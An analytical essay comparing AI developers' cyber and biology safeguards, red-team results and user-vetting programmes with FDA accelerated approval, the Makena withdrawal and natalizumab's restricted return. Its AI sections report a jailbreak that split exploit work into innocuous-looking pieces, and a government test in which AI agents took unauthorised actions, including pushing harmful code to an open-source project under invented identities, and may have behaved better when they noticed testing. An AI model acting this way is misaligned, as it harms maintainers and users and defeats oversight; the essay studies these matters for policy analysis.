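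A test in Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 justifies the change better than the 60% figure does. In the test, models without safeguards searched for flaws in open-source programs, starting from about 830 entry points, and then tried to exploit the flaws they found.

| Model, without safeguards | Trials in which it found a flaw | Times it took full control of the program |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 |
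| Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 13 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 78.7% | 17 |

The three models are about equally good at finding flaws. Opus 5 was already on public sale and let users search source code for them, so Fable 5.1 added little risk by allowing it too. The models differ in how well they write exploits, and Fable 5.1 still blocks requests for those. The weakness of this argument is that Anthropic is comparing the model with one it released earlier itself, as OpenAI did when it compared the full GPT-2 with the version it had published three months before.

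The safeguards also covered a more capable model than in June. On the Firefox test, Mythos 5.1 wrote a working exploit in 98% of trials, up from 88.4% for Mythos 5. Anthropic kept it in the lower of its two cyber risk tiers but wrote that the model was getting closer to the upper one.

### What Anthropic published about dangerous cyber requests

For Fable 5.1, Anthropic tested whether the classifiers miss dangerous requests by running them on a collection of harmful cyber requests. It reported that they "fully saturate this evaluation", meaning that they scored at or near the maximum. The August announcement lacked this kind of evidence. But the test covers only requests that Anthropic defines as harmful, which no longer include searching source code.

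The company and its contractors also tried to evade the safeguards. Anthropic's automated attacker did about as well against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5. The testing firm 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing that it could turn into a weapon. An automated attacker from another firm, Gray Swan, asked 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use questions. It got useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. By the rule of three, zero successes in 100 harmful questions is consistent with a success rate of up to 3%, if the questions were independent.

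Trajectory Labs produced the most informative result. Its testers sent over 6,500 requests in roughly 74 hours, trying to reproduce exploits for known flaws. They never got a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but they reported 11 possible breaks. In ten of these, they split the job into pieces that looked defensive or educational, such as a fix and a test for the fix, and never showed Fable 5.1 the target or the overall aim. Six of the ten sessions produced no working exploit. In the other four, a less capable model supplied the steps that turned the pieces into a working exploit.

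Anthropic says that its policy allows each piece, and that it expects less capable models to do about as well without Fable 5.1's help. If so, Fable 5.1 gave the testers no uplift. Anthropic could easily check this by giving the same testers a weaker model and the same 74 hours to do the same tasks, but it reported no such comparison.

These results also matter for a change to the 30-day data retention that Anthropic had introduced in June. On September 1 it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system in which business customers store the data in cloud accounts they control and, by default, carry out any human review themselves. The system was due to arrive in phases from the autumn. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with no retention. For those customers, Anthropic had suspended the safeguard designed to catch the method that Trajectory Labs used.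 They are probably less likely than anonymous subscribers to attack anyone, but a criminal who steals an employee's login would also benefit from the suspension.

Anthropic said its testing had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Critical is the top level of the scale it had drafted after the June shutdown, so the statement does not rule out less severe jailbreaks.

The system card reports both error rates for the model's trained refusals, which Anthropic measured without the classifiers. Through the API with no added instructions, Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless requests, compared with 0.01% for Fable 5, but gave harmful answers to 5.3% of harmful requests, up from 3.1%. The increase almost disappeared on Anthropic's website, where the model has standing instructions. Readers can use these rates to judge the trade-off, and could judge the biology update the same way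 if Anthropic published both rates for its classifiers.

Both Anthropic and its customers had reasons to want looser limits. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*. Axios also noted that many expected Anthropic to file for its stock-market listing that month. Customers complain about the requests a classifier wrongly blocks and seldom about the ones it wrongly allows, so commercial pressure mostly favors looser limits, though this doesn't make the changes unsafe.

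Anthropic again gave the public the strict version in its next release, on November 9. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says Fable 5.2 has strong cyber and biology safeguards, and directs organisations that need more access to two "recently expanded" programmes for vetted users. The price fell by a fifth, to $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

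### Checking the person instead of the request

A classifier can detect what someone is asking for, but seldom why. A penetration tester and an attacker may send identical requests, which even a retrained classifier cannot distinguish. The developer can instead vet users, much as regulators let only certified doctors prescribe certain dangerous drugs.

OpenAI has a programme of this kind called Trusted Access for Cyber. George Liu, who had enrolled in it, described Anthropic's programme as similar in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives a less restricted version of its services to select institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. OpenAI first reviews their biosafety and security controls, and it concedes that its standard safeguards can get in the way of legitimate researchers.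 It also temporarily restricted an entire model, GPT-5.6, by first offering it only to partners that the US government had approved.

Anthropic's cyber programme originally had one level of access, which relaxed the safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, it has had three levels since October 6, and all of them now include Mythos 5.1 and 5.2.

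| Level | What it unlocks | Who can apply | Maximum users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins, confirming that a flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Organisations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | 25 |

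An individual who applies for Defense Access shows a government photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and describes the work. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. For Red Team Access, it wants evidence that the applicant already does this work. A testing firm can cite an accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A company's internal team must document its security programme, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and show certificates, published work or a past report. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government.

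The programme checks identity and track record more thoroughly than it checks security. Applicants for Red Team Access have to run background checks on their staff, use company-controlled devices and replace access keys at least every seven days, but they attest to these controls themselves. A stolen account is a greater risk here than on the public service because whoever uses it can ask for exploits.

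No access level permits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data or election interference, and the biology safeguards apply at every level. By default, members may work only on their own organisation's systems and need separate approval to serve clients.

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It can also remove an organisation for serving customers without approval. An organisation on Anthropic's developer platform that exceeds its user limit loses the special access everywhere until it is back within the limit. Anthropic can therefore revoke access easily, as long as it notices the misuse. To help it do so, it requires members to let it retain their data, but exempts organisations that already have a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos.

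The life sciences programme started more slowly. In late August, Anthropic wrote that Fable would keep blocking requests for professional biology and drug development work. The company also said it had enrolled the first participants in the programme, which was designed with the US government. Participants use Mythos with safeguards suited to professional research, while safeguards in other fields are unchanged. By November, biomedical research organisations could apply.

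Anthropic has also tried restricting the model's outputs. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that risk is greatest when users can steer a model directly and much lower when they receive only a set product, such as a patch. Since August 21, business customers have been able to use Claude Security to scan their code with Mythos 5, and later Mythos 5.1. It returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes, and a person has to approve each patch. Users can't ask for an exploit, but a list of unpatched flaws is also useful to an attacker, so the product's safety depends on the rule that customers scan only code they own.

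### Whether the restrictions held

The tightest restriction failed within weeks. Anthropic had justified limiting Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations by its ability to choose who used the model, but in April Bloomberg reported that a small group of unauthorised users had gained access. *Anthropic Withheld Claude Mythos for Safety* summarises the report and notes that it did not explain how they got in, how long they had access or what they did with the model.

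Checks on ordinary accounts are even weaker. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes people who hid their location and purpose. One reached Claude from an unsupported region through rented computers in the United States, using an automatically generated account. Others sent requests through a platform that served many life scientists, including virologists with ties to military institutions. Anthropic eventually found and blocked them. The case supports identity checks for sensitive biology, since individual requests can look legitimate. It also shows that determined users will use someone else's identity or address.

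The restrictions were more effective at keeping out legitimate users abroad. As of June 2, Anthropic planned to keep expanding Project Glasswing in the United States and overseas. After the government's suspension, it restored Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations, but digit.fyi reported that international partners were still waiting in July. When Mythos 5.1 came out in September, Anthropic again limited it to a set of US organisations and said it was working with the government to add others at home and abroad. Nationality is a better guide to whom the US government can supervise than to who needs a defensive tool, because a hospital in Manchester runs much the same software as one in Boston.

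The wait matters because defenders' head start is temporary. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that recent open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, attackers could download a model with hacking ability similar to Mythos Preview's between August and November 2026, and a defender who gets access in December would have had no head start.

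The October programme is far more open to small applicants than Project Glasswing was, since a lone researcher or a volunteer maintainer with a paid account can apply for Defense Access. Individuals still can't apply for access to write exploits, however skilled they are. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and proof of recent work. These requirements are sensible proxies for trustworthiness, but a new firm wouldn't meet them even if its testers were excellent.

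### The July test, and the test that did not happen

Vetting users does not stop a model from misbehaving on its own. In a July 2026 cyber test, AISI deliberately gave AI agents internet access and switched off the developer's cyber safeguards. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In one case, an agent submitted harmful code to a genuine open-source project and used made-up identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it. A person rejected the code, and investigators found no harm outside the test.

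The user here was AISI, a government safety institute that would pass any vetting scheme. AISI pointed out that its setup did not reflect commercial use. But members of the cyber programme also work with relaxed safeguards, and many of their tasks involve attacking systems. A penetration tester with permission to attack one system needs a model that does not attack others.

AISI replayed the scenario and published the results in October as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Mythos 5 attacked just as often when told that the target was a real, unrelated person. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so the improvement may partly reflect better behaviour under observation. Results also improved in Anthropic's own simulations, where Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for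 Mythos 5. Anthropic cautioned that these figures do not predict how the model behaves in real use.

The incident changed testing more than it changed customers' access. Anthropic acknowledged failures in its security controls and the model's behaviour, paused some external cyber evaluations, and tightened containment and monitoring. AISI also changed the security of its test environment. In its August risk report, Anthropic cited recent incidents in cyber evaluations and raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned models would cause catastrophic harm, from "very low" to "low". It then released Mythos 5.1 to vetted users on September 1 and opened the three-level programme five weeks later. Mythos 5.1 had a lower rate of harmful actions than Mythos 5, which is some justification for releasing it. Anthropic had meanwhile put Mythos 5 into Claude Security, where customers choose which code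 it scans but cannot prompt it directly.

AISI did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release. Ticong, citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic had declined to provide the model and that this caused concern in the British government. Anthropic gave no public reason. The Cabinet Office said only that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". Neither side said whether the institute would receive the model later.

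There are two possible explanations, neither confirmed. One is that Mythos 5.1 was available only to US organisations, which would exclude AISI, a British institute. But Mythos 5 was under a similar restriction when AISI tested it in July. The other is the pause in external cyber evaluations, which fits the timing better. A company might reasonably want a safer test environment before handing over a stronger model.

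Whatever the reason, AISI's absence was a considerable loss, because in June its testers had got further against Fable 5's safeguards than the whole public bounty had. Anthropic brought in other outsiders for the new model, including the research organisation METR, which examined its ability to automate AI research, and the contractors who attacked its cyber safeguards. But AISI, which had the best record and no commercial tie to Anthropic, had reported an embarrassing failure in one model and then did not get the next one before launch. Other evaluators will have noticed that sequence, even if the two events are unrelated.

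## Accelerated drug approval: access first, proof later

Anthropic never said in advance what test would decide when Fable 5 could go on sale. Since 1992, by contrast, US drug regulators have let companies sell certain medicines for serious diseases before anyone has shown that the drugs help patients, on written terms stating what each company must prove afterwards.

### Approval on a prediction

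To sell a new drug in the United States, a company normally has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and effective. The FDA has traditionally expected two well-controlled trials as evidence of effectiveness. These trials measure how patients feel or function, or how long they live, unless earlier research has validated an indirect measure as a substitute. When a disease progresses slowly, such trials take many years.

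Accelerated approval shortens the wait by changing what the company measures. The drug must treat a serious or life-threatening disease and generally offer something that existing treatments do not. The company must show that the drug affects a surrogate endpoint. FDA's *Accelerated Approval Program* defines this as a marker, such as a laboratory measurement or an X-ray image, that experts think predicts a benefit but does not measure it. For cancer drugs, the marker is usually the share of patients whose tumours shrink. The FDA must judge the effect "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit.

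The evidence that a drug affects the marker is often weak, although in principle it must be as strong as for any other approval. The only extra uncertainty is meant to be whether the effect on the marker will benefit the patient. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (Tibau, Cliff and colleagues, 2025) examined the trials behind 133 cancer approvals whose final status the FDA had since decided. The median trial had 130 patients, and about two-thirds had no comparison group.

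Once the drug is on sale, the company must run a confirmatory trial, usually one that measures the benefit directly, by a date it has agreed with the FDA. If the trial succeeds, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one. If it fails, or if the company does not pursue it diligently, the FDA may withdraw the approval through a faster procedure than it uses for ordinary drugs. The condition, the deadline and the penalty are therefore written down before the drug is first prescribed, when nobody yet knows whether they will favour the company.

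The penalty is weaker than it looks because it ends only future sales. A company whose drug fails after eight years keeps the revenue from those years, so it has little reason to hurry a trial it expects the drug to fail.

The European Union has a similar scheme, the conditional marketing authorisation, for medicines that address an unmet medical need. The European Medicines Agency may recommend one when the benefit of having the medicine immediately outweighs the risk of incomplete data. The authorisation lasts one year. To renew it, the company must report on the studies it still has to complete, and the agency reassesses the balance of benefit and risk. FDA's *Project Confirm* mentions such built-in time limits as one way foreign schemes differ from the American one.

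A US approval continues until the FDA makes a case for withdrawing it, whereas a European one lapses unless the authorities renew it each year. The European company therefore has to justify keeping its approval, though European regulators can still renew it year after year while the medicine's trial remains unfinished.

### How often companies kept the promise

The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) checked the deadlines in 2022. According to its report, *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, the FDA's drug centre had granted 278 accelerated approvals by the end of 2021. In 104 cases the confirmatory trials were incomplete, and in 35 of those at least one trial had passed its original completion date. Four were between five and nearly twelve years late. Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes, had spent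 more than $18 billion in four years on the 18 drugs with overdue trials.

The 35 approvals that missed their dates are more than a third of the unfinished cases but only 13% of all accelerated approvals. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in drug regulation, mistakenly applied the one-third figure to all accelerated approvals. The 13% figure understates how many missed their dates, because the count leaves out every trial that a company finished late. The inspector general could calculate these figures only because a public database listed each trial's original date.

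A drug can complete its confirmatory trial without showing a benefit. Ian Liu of Harvard and colleagues studied cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from 2013 to 2017, so each had at least five years of follow-up. They counted each use of a drug separately, for a total of 46. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (2024) reports that 19 of the 46 had not lengthened patients' lives or improved their quality of life in confirmatory trials, and that results for another seven were not yet available. The other 20 (43%) had a demonstrated benefit. The FDA had converted 29 (63%) to regular approval, so at least nine uses received it without such a benefit.

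The FDA could convert them because it often accepted a surrogate the second time too. Of a larger group of 48 conversions in the same study, 29 relied on surrogate measures. Doctors can defend some of these decisions, since a patient may value more time before the cancer grows. Survival is also hard to measure when patients in the comparison group later switch to the new drug. But a second surrogate does little to resolve the doubt that made the approval conditional.

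*Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024), a report from the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR), adds a hopeful trend from Liu's study. The time the FDA took to withdraw a failed drug fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 over the period. Part of that fall arises because the study had less time to follow newer drugs. A drug approved in 2017 could not have taken 9.9 years to be withdrawn by the time of the study, and any slower withdrawals from that year had not happened yet.

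Tibau and colleagues covered a much longer period and found similar proportions. Of 167 cancer uses given accelerated approval from 1992 to 2022, 61% had been converted to regular approval by August 2024, 19% had been withdrawn, and 20% were still waiting. Of the 31 withdrawals, 12 followed a lack of benefit, nine followed a lack of any confirmatory data, and ten involved concerns about safety, efficacy or both. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* reports that 34 of the 102 converted uses had confirmatory trials showing longer survival. Those 34 reached regular approval after a median of about two years, compared with nearly four for the rest.

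### Makena: a condition that the drug failed

Makena was a weekly hormone injection for pregnant women who had previously given birth too early. Babies born before 37 weeks are more likely to die or fall seriously ill, and no other approved drug reduced that risk. Much of what follows comes from *Briefing Materials Supporting CDER’s Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Makena* (2022), in which FDA's drug centre argued for removing a drug it had approved.

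The first trial ran from 1999 to 2002 at 19 American university hospitals. Of the women who received the hormone, 37% gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those who received a placebo. The difference was large, but the researchers had planned the trial on the assumption that 37% of untreated women would give birth early, and the treated women did no better than that. Either the trial had recruited women at unusually high risk and the hormone had helped them, or the placebo group had done badly by chance.

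In 2006, the FDA's outside advisers also voted 16 to 5 that the trial's measure of success, preventing birth before 37 weeks, was not an adequate stand-in for the health of newborns. The agency changed its mind about this only after new research showed that babies born just a few weeks early also do worse than babies born at term. It granted accelerated approval on February 3, 2011, in a letter that identified by protocol number the trial the manufacturer had to complete.

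The second trial enrolled 1,708 women in nine countries. Its two main measures were births before 35 weeks and the share of newborns who died or had one of five serious complications.

| Outcome | First trial: Makena | First trial: placebo | Second trial: Makena | Second trial: placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth before 37 weeks | 37% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Birth before 35 weeks | 21% | 31% | 11% | 12% |
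| Birth before 32 weeks | 12% | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Newborn died or had a serious complication | 11.9% | 17.2% | 5.4% | 5.2% |

The second trial contradicted the first on early birth. In the first trial, the risk of birth before 37 weeks with Makena was 0.68 times the risk with placebo (confidence interval 0.54 to 0.84). In the second, it was 1.06 times (0.88 to 1.28). The intervals do not overlap, so these figures do not support the manufacturer's later argument that the second trial was too small to detect a real effect.

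The second trial is less decisive about the newborns' health. Its interval runs from 0.68 to 1.61, which is consistent with anything from a reduction in risk of about a third to an increase of more than half. The trial did not prove Makena useless, as several advisers said. One thought the evidence was "back to square zero", where it had been before anyone studied the drug.

The condition required the manufacturer to *verify* a benefit, so an inconclusive result counted against the drug. If the FDA had needed to prove that Makena did not work, the company could have kept selling it indefinitely.

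### Four years from failure to removal

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 8, 2019 | The manufacturer announces that the second trial failed |
| October 29, 2019 | Advisers vote 9 to 7 for withdrawal |
| October 5, 2020 | The FDA's drug centre formally proposes withdrawal |
| August 18, 2021 | The FDA grants the manufacturer a hearing |
| October 17–19, 2022 | The hearing takes place |
| January 19, 2023 | The presiding officer recommends withdrawal |
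| April 6, 2023 | The FDA withdraws Makena and its generic versions |

*Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations* (Witten, 2023) records that the manufacturer agreed the drug had not met the condition of its approval, and that the advisers voted 15 to 0 that it had not. The parties spent four years disputing whether the penalty should follow.

The law left room for that argument, because under it the FDA "may" withdraw a drug that fails. The FDA had also never had to order a removal, according to Fortune (2023), because every earlier manufacturer had withdrawn its product voluntarily once the agency made clear that it intended to do so. Covis, which had bought Makena by the time of the hearing, pointed to two other drugs, Proamatine and Iressa, that the FDA had allowed to stay on sale after their confirmatory trials failed.

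The formal procedure did not begin until 19 months after the trial result. Seven months after the result, Public Citizen, a consumer group, petitioned the FDA to withdraw the drug. The advisers' 9-to-7 vote, described in *A chronicle of the 17-alpha hydroxyprogesterone caproate story*, came three weeks later and gave the agency only weak support. The agency took almost another year to issue its proposal.

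The hearing took up most of the remaining time. The manufacturer had 15 days to request one and another 30 to submit its evidence, and it obtained an extension. The FDA then took more than eight months to grant the hearing. Its acting commissioner stepped aside because of her earlier involvement with the drug. Witten spent the following year settling disputes about documents, the questions for the advisers and the panel's membership.

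Covis, the manufacturer, argued at the hearing that the second trial had studied the wrong women. About 61% of them lived in Russia or Ukraine, and they were at lower risk than the Americans in the first trial. Preterm birth is a particular danger for Black women in the United States, and several patient groups feared that withdrawal would take away their only approved treatment. But the FDA found no sign in either trial that Makena worked better for Black women, and no effect among the second trial's American participants. Covis did see a benefit in one high-risk group, but it contained only 87 of the 1,708 women, and the company had picked it out after seeing the results.

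Accelerated approval was part of the reason the trial had so few Americans. Once women in the United States could get Makena from their doctors, few would accept any chance of a placebo. The manufacturer had enrolled most of its American participants before the approval and had to find the other participants abroad. Early access had weakened the evidence, and the manufacturer then cited the small number of Americans as a reason to discount the result. Covis offered to run another trial while it kept selling the drug. The FDA estimated that this would take at least ten more years, which would have meant two decades on the market without proof that Makena worked.

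Delay was also profitable. Before 2011, pharmacies mixed the same hormone for about $15 an injection, and the price rose almost a hundredfold after Makena's approval. However, doctors cut back on the treatment before the FDA acted. Covis reported that use had fallen by 45% since the second trial's publication, so publishing the result achieved about half of the reduction that withdrawing approval would have.

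The withdrawal took effect the day the FDA announced it. Covis had asked for time to let patients finish their courses and to sell its remaining stock, but the agency refused, RAPS reported. The FDA could stop new shipments, but it acknowledged that pharmacies and clinics already had some of the drug. It also couldn't do anything for women who had already taken Makena. One study had linked the hormone to cancer in children exposed before birth, though the FDA considered that evidence inconclusive.

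### The 2022 reform

Congress changed the rules on December 29, 2022, three weeks before Witten finished her report. It exempted withdrawals already in progress, so Makena's case continued under the old rules. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and companies must report on the trial's progress every six months. An FDA spokesperson told the Associated Press that the agency can also withdraw a drug "more quickly" when appropriate (Medical Xpress, 2024). Under the new procedure, a company can meet the commissioner or a deputy and appeal in writing, but it can no longer insist on a hearing like Makena's.

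Some evidence supports the requirement to start confirmatory trials early. Tibau and colleagues found that failed cancer drugs left the market after a median of 3.8 years if the confirmatory trial was already under way at approval, and after 7.3 years if it was not. The times in the two groups overlapped considerably, and there were only 31 withdrawals, so the true difference could be much smaller. Some difference would still make sense, because a company that has already enrolled its patients does not have to persuade them to risk a placebo when the drug is on sale.

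It would not have sped up Makena's second trial, though, which began in 2009, two years before the approval, and still took until 2018. The faster withdrawal procedure would have helped more, but only by shortening the 30 months after the FDA formally proposed withdrawal, and no statute required the agency to make that proposal sooner.

Much also depends on what "under way" means, because a company could satisfy a loose definition with a handful of patients. BioSpace's *When Are Confirmatory Trials 'Underway'?* describes the FDA's draft guidance, *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), as leaving a lot of room for interpretation.

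The fastest recent case is Zepzelca, a drug for small cell lung cancer. The FDA approved it in June 2020 because it shrank tumours. *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026) describes the confirmatory trial, which randomly assigned 724 patients to Zepzelca alone, Zepzelca with another drug, or ordinary chemotherapy. Patients on Zepzelca alone lived for a median of 8.7 months, compared with 10.7 months for those on chemotherapy. The manufacturer, Jazz Pharmaceuticals, announced the result on June 12, 2026, and the FDA withdrew the approval on September 30.

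That took 110 days, compared with nearly 1,500 for Makena. The case doesn't test the new powers, because Jazz asked for the withdrawal itself. Jazz also had less to lose than Covis, since Zepzelca is still separately approved as a maintenance treatment. Patients had still been taking the drug for six years based on a marker that turned out not to predict survival.

The reform does not cover the first judgement, whether a marker is good enough. After the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab on disputed evidence in 2021, the inspector general reviewed 24 accelerated approvals. HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* found problems with three of them. The FDA had approved all three despite objections from its own reviewers or its advisers. Two of the three drugs have since left the market, and the third's confirmatory trial is late. The inspector general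 recommended that the FDA define when its internal council on accelerated approval must give advice. The FDA disagreed, and the recommendation lapsed in May 2026.

Companies also fall behind on studies that the FDA requires after ordinary approvals. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) gives the example of Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases. The FDA approved it in 2021 and ordered a safety study of 300 patients, partly to look for liver damage. By the autumn of 2025, the company had enrolled 21. Meanwhile, the FDA identified dozens of cases of liver damage possibly or probably linked to the drug.

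### What patients gained by not waiting

The case for accelerated approval is that some of the drugs work, and that people with a fatal disease cannot wait for proof. Jeff Allen, who runs the advocacy group Friends of Cancer Research, told Precision Medicine Online that the programme had been "quite a successful" one. At a workshop that the National Academies summarised, some participants thought patients were entitled to risk taking a drug that might fail. Others replied that early sales discourage patients from joining trials, so later patients never learn whether the drug works. Makena's second trial is evidence for this objection.

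In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) looked at cancer drugs granted accelerated approval from 2012 to 2020. They estimated how many older Americans on Medicare took the drugs between that approval and the FDA's later decision. Then they used survival figures from the trials to model how much longer these people lived than they would have on standard treatment.

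About 179,000 people received early access and gained roughly 76,000 years of life, an average of five months each. But three approvals, one for melanoma and two for lung cancer, produced 68% of the gain. More than half of the patients took drugs that did not extend survival, and 17% took drugs for uses that the FDA or the manufacturer later withdrew. Medicare paid an extra $20.1 billion, about $263,000 for each year of life gained.

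These estimates leave out quality of life, and they stop at the end of 2022, when some patients who had benefited were still alive. On the other hand, when a prescription could have been for any of several cancers, the researchers assigned it to a use with a proven survival benefit. Even allowing for large errors, early access gave some patients years they would otherwise have lost.

How long failed drugs stay on sale largely determines whether the bargain is worth it. Let *p* be the share of drugs that work, *b* the benefit that one of them brings in a year of early access, and *h* the yearly harm from a drug that does not work, including side effects and wasted money. If working drugs take *c* years to reach regular approval and failed ones take *w* years to leave the market, early access does more good than harm when

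*p* × *b* × *c* > (1 − *p*) × *h* × *w*.

Among the settled cases in Tibau and colleagues' study, 77% of drugs converted, after a median of 3.1 years. If failed drugs are withdrawn after 3.8 years, the programme does more good than harm as long as *h* is less than 2.7 times *b*. When the trial had not started by the time of approval, withdrawal took 7.3 years, which lowers the limit to 1.4 times. Faster withdrawal therefore nearly doubles the limit without harming patients on working drugs.

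The calculation makes the programme look better than it is because it counts every conversion as a success. In Liu's study, at least nine of the 46 uses were converted to regular approval without evidence that patients lived longer or better, and those drugs no longer have a confirmatory trial that they could fail.

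## Drugs withdrawn and brought back under restrictions

Makena left the market because nobody could show that it worked. Other drugs work well but injure or kill a few of the people who take them, and regulators have sometimes let such a drug return after a withdrawal. These are the medical cases most like an AI model that a developer restricts and later releases more widely. The returning drug is chemically the same, so only the evidence, the rules or the choice of patients can have changed.

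When the FDA has allowed a withdrawn drug back on the market, it has limited the drug to fewer patients and required someone to count the harm. It has been less reliable about checking later whether the restrictions are still worth keeping.

### How a restricted drug reaches a patient

Since 2008 the FDA has restricted risky drugs through programmes called Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies (REMS). Some of them only inform people. Of about 75 programmes in late 2014, 36 consisted of letters, fact sheets and websites, according to *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)*. The other 39 also had "elements to assure safe use", the strictest form, which control who may handle the drug. FDA's *What's in a REMS?* describes six of these elements:

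- Doctors need special training or certification to prescribe the drug.
- Pharmacies and clinics need certification to dispense it.
- Patients can receive it only in certain places, such as hospitals equipped to treat a bad reaction.
- The pharmacist needs proof of a safe condition first, such as a negative pregnancy test for a drug that causes birth defects.
- Doctors monitor each patient during treatment, and sometimes afterwards.
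- Each patient joins a registry, which records what happens to them.

The FDA may refuse to approve a drug or may need to have it withdrawn if its risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS) lacks elements to assure safe use, according to American Nurse. The only thing every REMS must contain is a timetable for assessing whether it is meeting its goals.

### Natalizumab: suspended after three months

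Natalizumab, sold as Tysabri, treats multiple sclerosis by stopping certain immune cells from damaging the body. Its manufacturer suspended sales in 2005, and the FDA allowed the drug back the next year under a programme much like what would later be called a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS).

| Date | What the evidence showed | What the FDA allowed |
|---|---|---|
| November 2004 | Fewer relapses after a year of treatment | General sale to patients with relapsing MS |
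| February 2005 | Two cases of a rare brain infection, one of them fatal | No dosing in trials (the manufacturer suspended sales itself) |
| February 2006 | No further cases among about 3,100 trial patients | A resumed clinical trial |
| June 2006 | The same study, reviewed by outside advisers | Sale to registered patients, mainly those whom other drugs had failed |
| January 2012 | Three risk factors, one of which a blood test can detect | Continued sale, with a warning that sorts patients by risk |

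The first approval was accelerated. Taken alone, natalizumab had cut the risk of relapse in people with MS by 66% compared with a placebo. According to FDA's *Suspended Marketing of Tysabri (natalizumab)*, about 1,100 patients had taken the drug for a year or more by then, and the trials had produced no case of progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), the brain infection that later appeared. By the rule of three, no cases in 1,100 patients is consistent with a first-year risk of up to 2.7 per 1,000, and it provides no information about the risk in the second year.

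PML comes from the JC virus, which most people catch in childhood and carry without symptoms. In people with weakened immune systems, the virus can attack the brain, and it usually kills or severely disables them. The first two patients were in natalizumab's confirmatory trials and had taken the drug for more than two years. Those trials were meant to test whether the benefit lasted into a second year, and they revealed a danger that the shorter trials could hardly have detected.

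Two cases of PML were stronger evidence than two cases of a common illness would have been, because PML almost never occurs in people with healthy immune systems and neither patient had a known risk factor. The manufacturer, Biogen Idec, voluntarily suspended sales on February 28, 2005. The FDA acknowledged at the time that it did not yet know how the drug and the infection were related.

In the notice announcing the suspension, the FDA also described the evidence that would guide any return. It expected data from the clinical trials within months, including examinations of treated patients for early signs of PML. It did not name an acceptable infection rate, but outsiders knew which study to wait for and could later check that it had been done.

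### The search for hidden cases

Three cases were known, the third in a patient with Crohn's disease, and there might have been dozens more. To find out, researchers invited people who had received natalizumab in trials for MS, Crohn's disease or rheumatoid arthritis to come in for examination, and 3,116 took part. Each patient had a physical examination and a brain scan, and some gave spinal fluid to be tested for the virus's DNA. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, coordinated the laboratory work and described the study in *Evaluation of Patients Treated With Natalizumab Finds No New Cases* (2006).

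Doctors referred 44 patients with suspicious symptoms, scans or blood results to an independent committee of three specialists. None of the 44 had detectable viral DNA in their spinal fluid, and the committee confirmed only the three cases already known. Biogen Idec and its partner Elan supported the scans and supplied some laboratory materials, but the committee decided what counted as a case.

Three cases in 3,116 patients is a rate of about 1 in 1,000. An estimate based on three cases is very uncertain, however. If the true risk would produce 8.77 cases on average in a group this size, there is still a 2.5% chance of seeing three or fewer. If it would produce only 0.62, there is a 2.5% chance of seeing three or more. The 95% interval therefore runs from

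0.62 / 3,116 ≈ 0.2 per 1,000

to

8.77 / 3,116 ≈ 2.8 per 1,000,

or from about 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 355.

The study ruled out, fairly convincingly, a large number of unnoticed infections among the trial patients. These patients had taken natalizumab for 17.9 months on average, and the researchers warned that they did not know the risk of longer treatment. They also could not promise that the patients they had examined would stay well. The study did not formally include the about 7,000 people who had taken the drug outside the trials, though the researchers thought that doctors would probably have diagnosed such a severe disease.

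### Back on sale, with a registry

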